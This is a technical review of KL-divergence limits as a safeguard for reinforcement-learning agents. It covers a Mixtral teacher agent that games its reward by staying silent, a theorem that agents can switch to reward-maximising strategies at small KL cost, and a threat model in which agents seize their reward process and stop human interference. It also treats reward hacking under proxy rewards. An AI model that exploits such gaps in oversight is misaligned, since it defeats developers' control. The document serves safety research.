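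If 10 nats are enough to make an event certain, the base policy must give it a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in as many as one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. They therefore guess that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that generated Mixtral's training data, even though it is at most 10 nats from Mixtral. If so, this behaviour is more likely under the base policy than among the people it imitates, and the agent exploits the difference.

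A KL of 10 nats implies a base probability of at least one in 22,000 only if the agent produces the behaviour every time, and the 10-nat agents did so only part of the time. If an agent is silent in half its episodes, the inequality for a single event gives a much weaker bound, and the base probability could be as low as one in 2 billion with a total KL of 10 nats. The 20-nat agents fell silent more reliably, but 20 nats only requires a base probability of at least one in 485 million. It is much harder to judge by intuition whether real teachers fall silent less often than that.

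Nobody counted how often such conversations occur in the training data either. Mixtral learned from a broad collection of text, which presumably includes blank worksheets, templates and badly extracted web pages as well as transcripts of people talking. Silence after a "Teacher:" label could be more common there than in real classrooms. If so, Mixtral may be predicting its data accurately, but the data are a poor stand-in for a trusted teacher. A developer who relies on the base policy to rule out bad behaviour gets the same result under either explanation, but the remedies differ. The accompanying theorem concerns the other explanation, in which an imitator cannot rule out behaviour its demonstrator would never show.

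### One reward, one model, and what came after

The experiment used only one reward, and the model could exploit it by staying silent because an empty reply scored 0.5 and each reply was rewarded separately. Scoring empty replies zero, or averaging the scores over the episode, would probably have removed this exploit. We therefore can't estimate from this experiment how often a flawed reward leads to this kind of collapse, but it does show that a total budget of 10 or 20 nats may not prevent a simple, repetitive behaviour that the reward favours.

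Cohen and colleagues trained only one layer on top of a frozen Mixtral, whereas developers normally adjust weights throughout a language model. That layer has about 393 million weights, but a single layer can more easily learn to favour a line break everywhere than to encourage a student. This limit, rather than the base policy, could explain some of the agent's preference for a simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues say that both their base model and their training process are too weak to test the theorem directly. Mixtral dates from 2023. A stronger base model might predict teachers more accurately, which would increase the KL divergence from staying silent, or it might recognise the silent pattern after fewer exchanges, which would reduce it.

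They suggest that their result helps explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. The explanation fits, but the teacher experiment has only the classifier's score and a weak judge, with no gold reward model to measure how quality falls as the KL grows.

Nobody seems to have published a replication with Mixtral or a newer model. The nearest result is from a 2026 paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. It argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, the best policy for a KL-regularised objective tends to put most of its probability on a single high-reward region. On this argument, the objective causes the loss of variety, whichever training algorithm is used. This is consistent with the teacher's repetitive output, although the paper analyses KL penalties and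 the teacher had a KL cap.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, discussing Cohen and colleagues' paper, compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In both cases an optimiser searches within a small distance of normal data for a point that a faulty model scores highly. The commenter wondered whether outputs should have to look normal at several scales, for example in a high-level summary as well as token by token. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between the two policies' summaries cannot exceed the total KL between their transcripts, even though a transcript of blank lines would have an odd summary. A check on summaries would therefore add something only if it used a better model of normal conversation than the base policy.

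In another forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter thinks the KL term keeps a model's sentences natural but hardly restrains its long-term plans. The commenter expects fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant exploitation of the reward. The teacher experiment gives some support to the claim about long-term plans, since a few early replies determined the rest of the episode, but it produced blank lines rather than fluent argument.

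Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) later proposed a different kind of restraint in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent believes very large negative rewards are possible, even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes wary of untried schemes because it has much to lose. The proposal is theoretical. It changes what the agent expects from unfamiliar actions, whereas the teacher experiment limited how far the agent could move from Mixtral.

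## Why a limit on KL from an imitator loses force over time

The teacher's budget limited its divergence from Mixtral, but Mixtral only approximates the people whose writing it learned from. In the paper's theoretical half, Cohen and colleagues ask how much a KL budget protects a developer when the base policy is an ideal imitator. They prove that an agent can switch to a near-optimal reward-seeking strategy using a roughly fixed number of nats of KL, regardless of how long it then follows that strategy or how many demonstrations the imitator learned from.

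### Trained, base and trusted policies

The trusted policy is the demonstrator that the base policy imitates, such as a group of humans. It can have flaws, as long as it avoids the outcomes the developer fears. The developer wants to limit the trained policy's KL from the trusted policy, but can measure only its KL from the base policy, because nobody can calculate how likely humans are to take each action.

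Cohen and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a small KL from the base policy does not guarantee a small KL from the trusted policy. Suppose the trusted policy always chooses tails, the base policy chooses heads 0.5% of the time, and the trained policy is an exact copy of the base policy, so its KL from the base policy is zero. The trusted policy's KL from the base policy is ln(1/0.995), or 0.005 nats per step. But the trained policy's KL from the trusted policy is infinite, because it sometimes chooses heads and the trusted policy never does. Over 1,000 steps, the trained policy chooses heads at least once in 99.3% of runs.

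Ordinary imitation learning tends to leave errors of this kind in place. Training a model to predict demonstrations minimises the KL of the trusted policy from the base policy, which averages over what the demonstrators do. Giving 0.1% probability to something they never do adds only 0.001 nats per step to this KL.

### Prediction with a mixture of programs

The ideal imitator in the theorem is a Bayesian mixture over a list of candidate policies. It gives each candidate $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights add up to 1. After each action by the demonstrator, it multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. Its prediction, $\xi$, is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

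Suppose one candidate always chooses tails, another chooses heads half the time, and both start with equal weight. Ten tails in a row make the first candidate 1,024 times as likely as the second. The mixture then gives heads a probability of about 0.05%. More tails lower that probability, but it never reaches zero.

A mixture gives any sequence of actions at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that candidate $\nu$ gives it, because $\nu$'s share is one of the terms in the average and none of the terms is negative. Therefore

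$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi) \le \ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

for sequences of any length. If the trusted policy is among the candidates, its total KL from the mixture stays below a fixed number forever, which is an excellent guarantee for a predictor. But the same inequality holds for every other candidate, including those that behave like no human demonstrator.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the broadest mixture of this kind. It includes every computer program that outputs probabilities, and a program of n bits has a prior weight of 2^-n. A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

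Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given job, such as printing a number, computing a function or recognising whether an event has happened. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Printing the results of a million coin flips almost always takes a program of about a million bits.

### A twin for every program

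Let $U$ be the agent's utility function, such as its total reward over a life of $m$ steps, and let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time. The theorem concerns a policy that scores above some chosen value $v$, which can be anything below the best achievable. The score is the expected utility according to the mixture, which also predicts how the environment will respond. Cohen and colleagues bound that policy's total KL from the mixture over the rest of the agent's life. Their proof has six steps:

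1. Write a program that searches through policies until it finds one that scores above $v$, and call that policy $\pi^*$. To know when to stop, the search needs the code for $U$ and one number $u$, which is $v$ times the probability that the mixture gives to the history so far.
2. For every program $s$ in the mixture, construct a twin that runs $s$ until $E$ has happened and runs $\pi^*$ afterwards. The twin is longer than $s$ by at most $\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d$ bits, where $d$ is the fixed amount of code that joins the parts.
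3. Since each extra bit halves a program's prior weight, the twin has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of $s$.
4. Until $E$ happens, the twin and the original make identical predictions. The demonstrations therefore multiply both weights by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays the same.
5. The originals' weights add up to 1, so the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total. Once $E$ has happened, every twin follows $\pi^*$. The mixture therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it.
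6. The log-ratio of $\pi^*$ to the mixture is then at most $\Delta\ln 2$ for every sequence, so its average, the total KL, is also at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats.

The theorem is printed with the bound $\Delta/\log 2$, but the last step of its proof gives $\Delta \ln 2$. With natural logarithms, the printed bound is about 1.44 nats per bit and the proof gives 0.69, so the theorem is true but its bound is about twice as large as necessary.

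If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the switch adds at most 69 nats of KL. Over a lifetime of 100,000 tokens, that averages 0.0007 nats per token, about a fourteenth of the KL that the 57% policy adds at each step.

More data doesn't help (step 4), because every demonstration so far fits a twin exactly as well as it fits the original, even if the demonstrators never behaved like $\pi^*$. Only a demonstration from after $E$ could distinguish the two, and there are none.

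Step 6 bounds the log-ratio of each episode as well as the average. So if we counted the teacher's budget episode by episode, $\pi^*$ would use at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats in any run.

The theorem implies that the KL limit barely excludes near-optimal policies, which is dangerous only if those policies are harmful. Cohen and colleagues add an assumption under which they are. They consider an agent that acts in the real world and earns reward through some physical process, and they suppose that the only way to keep the reward near its maximum permanently is to seize control of that process and stop people from interfering. Near-optimal policies are then the ones a developer most wants to exclude.

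### Three effects of a longer horizon

The remaining lifetime affects the bound only through the length of the description of $U$, which has to include the number of steps $m$. A standard encoding that Ebtekar and Cohen also use takes at most about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits for a whole number $n$. That is about 29 bits for a life of a million steps. Doubling the life adds about one bit, or 0.7 nats, whereas the total KL allowed by a per-token limit would double.

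A penalty on the total KL has the same weakness when reward accrues at every step. With a coefficient of 0.1, a switch to $\pi^*$ that adds 69 nats of KL incurs a one-time penalty of 6.9 points. If $\pi^*$ earns 0.001 points more per step than the base policy, it makes up the penalty after 6,900 steps, and its net gain grows with every later step.

A longer horizon also brings more unprecedented events, because at least one happens at every step. For example, the history is exactly $T$ steps long only at step $T$, and this event takes about $K(T)$ bits to describe. When the history, including all the demonstrations, is a trillion steps long, describing the current step number takes at most about 50 bits, or 35 nats. Ten times as much data raises this bound by only 2.5 nats.

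An agent that can wait may do better than the logarithmic bound, because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, 1,099,511,627,776 is $2^{40}$. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the history lengthens, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even the triple logarithm of the length eventually exceeds it. But the result doesn't limit how long the agent may have to wait, and the simplest event might come long after the agent's life ends. An agent with a fixed lifetime can therefore rely only on the logarithmic bound.

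Simple new events also occur in ordinary life, such as a date field reading 2027 for the first time. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving car developers, who keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Third, an agent can save its KL budget for later. By the chain rule, the total KL over a life is the KL before a given step plus the expected KL from that step on. An agent that copies the base policy exactly until $E$ happens therefore still has its whole budget at that point. This works as long as the reward doesn't require urgent action. Unused nats in the teacher's budget also stayed available for later tokens.

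With a cap on each step, the agent can't carry unused KL over to later steps, but over a long enough life the cap may still only delay the switch. Suppose that at every step the twins give a probability of $2^{-100}$ to some distinctive action that would begin a strategy like $\pi^*$, and that no other program predicts that action. A cap of 0.0098 nats lets the agent take the action about once in 6,000 steps. After the action, nearly all of the mixture's weight is on programs that predicted it, so continuing the strategy adds almost no KL. Over 100,000 steps, the agent is almost certain to start the strategy.

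### How large the constant is

The theorem gives no value for $\Delta$. Cohen and colleagues describe $d$ as small, about as much code as it takes to implement a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text, and even compact code for this would probably take hundreds of characters.

The term $K(u)$ is also awkward, because $u$ contains the probability of the whole history, a tiny number with a long expansion. Cohen and colleagues point out that $v$ is free, so one can choose it to make $u$ simple and accept a slightly lower score. A program can specify $u$ to within 1% using the nearest power of two and about seven more bits. For a history of a trillion tokens with one or two bits of surprise each, this comes to roughly 60 bits, or 40 nats.

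The table shows how long an agent would have to run before a steady per-token allowance covers the cost of switching.

| Extra length of the twin | Cost of switching, at most | Tokens needed at 0.0098 nats each | Tokens needed at 0.0001 nats each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 69 nats | about 7,000 | about 690,000 |
| 1,000 bits | 693 nats | about 70,000 | about 7 million |
| 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | 5,545 nats | about 560,000 | about 55 million |

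A budget of 10 or 20 nats, like the teacher's, is only 14 or 29 bits. If the twins need a kilobyte, the theorem gives no reason to think such a budget would fail. The theorem is much more worrying if a developer sets a limit per token and then lets an agent run for months. But it gives only an upper bound on the KL needed, and an agent may find a route that needs less, as the silent teacher did.

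The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) acknowledge in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a different language would change the programs' relative lengths and that nobody has a clear criterion for choosing one. With an unlucky choice, $d$ could be enormous. It would still be a constant, so the argument would still hold for very long horizons, but those horizons could be longer than any agent will ever run.

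### Whether real models behave like the mixture

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because that would require determining what every program eventually outputs. Cohen and colleagues show that a computer can approximate both the mixture and an agent that maximises utility under a KL limit, and that the limit becomes weak as the computation grows without bound, but they don't show how fast. Their agent also searches over all policies, whereas ordinary training might never find $\pi^*$.

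The proof requires the list of candidates to include, for every program, a version that switches after $E$. A language model is a single set of weights, and nothing guarantees that it reserves probability for such switches. Ebtekar and Cohen cite three recent papers for the idea that neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction, but they treat this as a possibility. The Mixtral experiment supports part of the analogy, since the base policy came to assign high probability to silence after a few empty replies. It did not test whether near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, because silence scored well only because of a quirk in that reward.

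Some readers of the paper have questioned whether imitation is a special problem. They argue that if a developer can extrapolate from past rewards to what deserves a reward in a new situation, an imitator should be able to extrapolate from past behaviour to what is normal there. Others reply that rewards extrapolate further than behaviour, because a person can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that lead there. The theorem's setup favours the second view, since $U$ is a fixed program that applies to every history, whereas the mixture has to predict what people would do. The contrast is weaker for a learned reward model, which also has to generalise to new situations.

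Replacing the KL limit with a cap on total variation distance would make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise reward, even if the base policy is the trusted policy itself. With a cap of 0.05, an agent could follow the reward-maximising strategy in one episode out of 20, although the trusted policy would never do so. A KL limit rules that out if the base policy gives the strategy a probability of exactly zero, but an open-minded imitator always gives it some probability.

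### When the imitator is too confident

Real imitators can fail in the opposite direction. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to walk and to handle objects with a dexterous hand. Their base policy was a neural network that imitated expert demonstrations by predicting a normal distribution over each movement. Near the demonstrations, the spread of that distribution reflected how much the experts varied. Away from them, where the network had no information, the spread shrank almost to zero when it should have widened.

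For two normal distributions, the per-step KL is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the trained policy's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the base policy's. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the two means are 0.1 apart. If $\sigma_0$ is also 0.1, the KL is 0.5 nats. If $\sigma_0$ shrinks to 0.01, it is 97 nats. In unfamiliar states, then, the penalty forced the robots towards predictions that were poor as well as overconfident, and training became slow and unstable.

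Rudner and colleagues found that common regularisation techniques did not fix the problem. They argue that setting a minimum spread would not fix it either, because the spread has to grow with distance from the data. When they replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows in this way, the robots learned much better.

Their remedy gives the trained policy more freedom in states that the demonstrations don't cover, and Theorem 1 relies on that freedom. The freedom is useful for a robot learning to open a door, but it may be dangerous for an agent that has a flawed reward and runs for a long time. An overconfident base policy would not be a dependable safeguard either, because its confident prediction in a new state may be unlike anything the demonstrators would do.

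How far an imitator can stray from its demonstrator also depends on the horizon. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) bounds a student model's total KL from the teacher model it learns from, which is the direction that the coin example leaves uncontrolled. Its strongest assumption is that no possible student makes any episode more than $e^{B}$ times as likely as the teacher does. The paper then shows that a learner can get within a factor of order $B$ of the best student's total KL, plus an error that is proportional to $B$ and shrinks with more training episodes. It also proves that no learner with the best possible error rate can improve on that factor in the worst case.

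The horizon doesn't appear in these formulas, but Liu and colleagues warn that $B$ may grow with it. If a student's probability for an action can exceed the teacher's by 1% at each step, $B$ can reach about 1,000 over 100,000 steps. They also cite Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), who used a different measure of distance and showed that ordinary next-token prediction can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor proportional to the horizon when no student can match the teacher exactly. In the coin example no finite $B$ exists, because the teacher never chooses heads. Their framework also assumes access to the teacher's probabilities, which is possible when the teacher is another model but not when it is a human demonstrator.

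A finite $B$ would connect the three policies. Let $\pi$ be the trained policy, $\beta$ the base policy and $\tau$ the trusted policy. If $\beta$ never gives an episode more than $e^B$ times the probability that $\tau$ gives it, then $\ln(\beta/\tau)$ is at most $B$ for every episode, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\ln\frac{\beta}{\tau}\Big] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) + B.$$

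This hardly restrains anything when $B$ is 1,000 nats, though if $B$ were zero, a KL limit from the base policy would be at least as strict as the same limit from the trusted policy.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy with that property, which they take from the 2021 paper. The imitator keeps a weighted list of candidates, as before, but uses only a top set of them. A candidate belongs to the top set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all candidates with equal or greater weight, itself included, where $\alpha$ is a small number the developer chooses. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives it.

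These probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the candidates disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. Suppose one candidate gives A 70% and B 30%, and another gives A 40% and B 60%. The imitator uses the lower number for each action, so it chooses A 40% of the time, chooses B 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 30%.

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the demonstrator's own prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the demonstrator stays in the top set forever. As long as it does, the imitator never gives any action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take, such as heads in the coin example, gets probability zero. A twin in the top set now makes the imitator more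 careful, because the twin's predictions differ from its original's after $E$, and the imitator then asks for help.

Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". However, if the KL limit is large enough, an agent can still frequently do things that the demonstrator rarely does.

The main drawback is that the method takes up the demonstrator's time. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2021 that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite, even over an infinite life. By a standard inequality, the expected number of requests over $T$ steps then grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. Making $T$ a thousand times larger therefore raises this bound by a factor of a hundred.

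A simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients illustrates the method. The imitator starts with 531,441 candidate models of how she chooses. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of about 487 times across 20 runs, and no client quit. The true demonstrator was among the candidates, and the list was short enough for a computer to update every candidate's weight.

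Neither condition holds for a language model that imitates people. If the shortest program for the demonstrators' behaviour took 1,000 bits, their prior weight would be about $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller. The top set would then be very large at first, and the imitator would presumably ask about almost everything until the data had ruled out most of the candidates in that set. Restricting the candidates to fast programs makes the imitator computable but still impractical.

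Cohen and colleagues say that finding a tractable approximation is an open problem. They say a group of separately trained models might approximate the top set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless someone can argue convincingly that the group covers every important possibility. They also accept that staying near human behaviour could limit an agent with superhuman abilities. Some readers object more strongly that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something no demonstrator could.

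Ebtekar and Cohen use requests for help differently. Their agent, which is averse to very large losses, maximises expected reward most of the time. It hands control to a trusted mentor at random moments, which become rarer, and whenever its own prediction of future reward falls below a threshold. The safety proof uses much the same construction as the twins. Some of the environments that the agent considers possible match all its experience so far, then give the worst reward, $-L$, forever once a simple event $E$ happens. If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, these environments lower the prediction below the threshold, and the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does.

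For an event with $K(E)+C$ equal to 100 bits, $L$ must be about $10^{30}$. Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on the number of times the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to $L$, so with $L$ this large, the limit exceeds the lifetime of any real agent. The agent is also uncomputable, and it avoids harmless new actions along with harmful ones. It could build a successor that lacks the safeguard and that the mentor might be unable to stop.

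## Agent episodes: small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The theorem about imitators treats an agent's entire lifetime as one long sequence. Developers usually train agents on shorter episodes made up of turns. In each turn the agent writes a message or a tool call, and then a user, a search engine or a file system responds.

### Adding up fifty turns

Lior Shani, Oran Lang and colleagues prove in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that the total KL of an episode is the expected sum of the KL at each turn. The history at each turn can be the whole conversation so far or, for an agent that uses tools, the original request plus a summary of the tools' results.

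If a trained policy diverges from the base policy by an average of 0.005 nats per token, an episode of 50 turns with 400 tokens each accumulates 2 nats per turn and 100 nats in total. The per-token divergence is small, about the KL divergence of a 55/45 choice between two options from a 50/50 choice. But the total is enough for the trained policy to always produce an event that the base policy produces once in about $10^{43}$ episodes.

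When Shani and colleagues train on an early turn, they include later turns in their estimate of the reply's value and subtract the KL penalty for each one. The token-level losses in many current programs leave out this later divergence. Shani and colleagues also argue that people can't judge a single reply well without seeing how the conversation continues. For example, a car dealer's very high opening price may seem like a mistake until the sale goes through.

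They tested this on simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, with Gemini Ultra as the judge. They used RLHF to train one model on judgements of whole conversations and another on judgements of single replies. The model trained on whole conversations won 82% of comparisons when the models had 3 billion parameters and 55% when they had 770 million.

### From actions to states

KL divergence has a similar blind spot. It compares the words and commands that two policies are likely to produce, whereas a developer usually cares about results, such as whether a database is intact or a patient's blood sugar is healthy. Reinforcement learning researchers describe such results with the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it with a discount factor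 $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 when the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and 0 otherwise. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward depends only on its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same measure earn the same average reward, even if their episodes look very different.

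The divergence between two occupancy measures can never exceed the total KL of the episode. To see why, pick a time $t$ at random with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and record the state and action at that time. The record follows the occupancy measure exactly. It is also only part of the history up to $t$, so by the data-processing inequality its divergence is at most the sum of the per-step divergences up to $t$. Mixing the records from different times cannot increase the divergence either. With $k_i$ for the expected per-step KL at step $i$, this gives

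$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0}) \le \sum_{t}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t\sum_{i\le t}k_i = \sum_i \gamma^i k_i \le \sum_i k_i.$$

The middle step holds because step $i$ contributes to every time from $i$ onwards, and the probabilities of those times sum to $\gamma^i$. A similar argument applies to any other summary of an episode, such as the final contents of a disk.

For a language model writing text, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the first inequality is an equality, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The equality also holds for an agent that uses tools if "state" means the full transcript, including the tools' outputs, since the environment's probabilities cancel. A developer therefore learns something new from the occupancy measure only if the state leaves out part of the transcript, which requires deciding which differences matter.

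### A small average and a large change

The average per-step KL is $1-\gamma$ times the discounted sum, so the KL divergence between the occupancy measures can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that average. With $\gamma = 0.999$, an average of 0.005 nats per step allows a divergence of up to 5 nats.

A small change in the probability of an irreversible action can greatly change outcomes. Suppose that at each step the base policy has a one in 10,000 chance of overwriting a database that has no backup, and the trained policy has a one in 1,000 chance. The per-step KL is 0.0014 nats, a seventh of the 57% policy's. Over 1,000 steps, the base policy destroys the database in 9.5% of episodes and the trained policy in 63%. On average, the database is missing for about 5% of the episode under the base policy and 37% under the trained policy. The total KL is only 0.89 nats, because KL stops accumulating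 once the database is destroyed.

Now suppose a trained policy takes the same actions as the base policy but words its messages differently. At each of 20,000 tokens, it picks one of two interchangeable phrasings 55% of the time instead of 50%. The total KL is 100 nats, more than a hundred times the total in the first example, but the database is as safe as before. The best policy under a penalty on total KL would not reword anything, but rewording can easily build up when there is no penalty, or when a reward model also happens to score a certain style higher.

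A low total KL is therefore good evidence that outcomes have not changed much. We can infer little about outcomes from a high total, or from a low per-step average over a long episode.

### Regularising states instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the change in the occupancy measure directly. They define a reasonable but flawed reward as an $r$-correlated proxy, whose correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

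They measure the change in occupancy with the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. If both gains are in units of the reward's standard deviation under the base policy, their theorem states that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\Big).$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but with a proxy gain of 0.5 the true reward could fall by 0.125. The proof also shows that the proxy gain can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A policy is therefore guaranteed to improve the true reward only if its proxy gain is more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the largest possible at that divergence, where $r$ is the correlation. That fraction is 60% for a correlation of 0.8, 87% for 0.5 and 95% for 0.3.

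The theorem applies only if the trained policy never does anything the base policy has no chance of doing. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. In those environments, a developer who follows the bound ends up with a policy that performs only as well as the base policy.

Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), estimates the divergence by training a discriminator, a network that predicts whether a state and action came from the trained policy or the base policy. The discriminator's output approximates the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies' occupancy shares, and training lowers the reward where that ratio is high.

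They tested it in five environments:

- In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Without regularisation, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway flowed freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
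- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy favours saving money on it.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but it also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant appear watered.
- In an RLHF task, a large reward model stands in for the truth and a small one is the proxy.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. For RLHF, the penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same, so the last column shows the effect of switching from KL to chi-squared.

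| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The gap between actions and outcomes is clearest in the insulin results, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but left its patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. No coefficient for the KL penalty on actions improved on the base policy there, while the occupancy penalty performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward (−43.4). Most of that improvement came from switching from actions to occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. In traffic, the KL penalty on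 actions already captured most of the available gain.

Each figure uses the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, but a developer who doesn't know the true reward could not choose it that way. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more in practice than the best case. The agents in four of the five environments are small simulated controllers, not language models.

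### Why averaging defeats the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost any penalty on the average divergence between action distributions fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward. For each of these penalties, there is an environment where a policy scores better on the penalised objective but worse on the true reward.

The proof uses four states, and the two policies behave differently in only one of them. Under the base policy, an agent in this first state moves to a second with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and never returns, so it spends equal shares of its discounted time in the two states. The trained policy doubles the probability of moving, which raises the second state's share to about two-thirds. The true reward is higher in the first state and the proxy reward is higher in the second, but the two rewards agree in the remaining two states, which makes them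 correlated overall.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the probability of moving rises from 1% to 2%, which gives a per-step KL of 0.0039 nats. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which gives 0.0004 nats. The harm stays about the same while the average penalty shrinks towards zero. However, the discounted sum of the KL over an episode that starts in the first state is about 0.13 nats in both cases. A penalty on that sum would not vanish as the horizon grows, so this counterexample applies only to penalties on the average KL.

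### A worst-case version

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise ORPO for trusting one particular proxy and for a weak guarantee in the worst case. Their method considers every reward function that has the required correlation with the proxy, finds the one that is worst for the current policy, and trains the policy against it. With $g$ for the proxy gain, and both gains in the same units as before, their guarantee is

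$$\text{true gain} \ge r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.46 instead of 0.375. Both guarantees become positive only when $g^2$ exceeds $(1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the new bound strengthens the guarantee for policies that already had one but doesn't extend it to any others.

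Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than ORPO in all the environments they tried, which is expected because their method optimises worst-case reward. They also report higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence for their method. Both methods still need a value for the correlation, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Both also depend on the discriminator, and Liu and colleagues show that accurate occupancy estimates are crucial to robustness. The correlation gives no information about states that the base policy never visits, and the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

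### Discounting makes late divergence cheap

Tirumala and colleagues multiply both the reward and the KL at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one nat of KL at step 500 counts as 0.0066 nats at the start of the episode. The reward at step 500 shrinks by the same factor, so discounting doesn't change the trade-off between KL and reward within the same step.

Discounting weakens the penalty on an early action that leads to divergence much later. With a discount factor of 0.99, if a decision at the first step leads to 10 nats of divergence at step 500, the objective penalizes that decision for only 0.07 nats. A cap of 10 nats on the discounted total is even looser. It allows about 1,500 nats at step 500 if the agent has not diverged earlier, so an agent can diverge more by saving its budget for later. Discounting is therefore a poor fit for irreversible harm, since deleting a database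 does as much harm at step 500 as at step 1.

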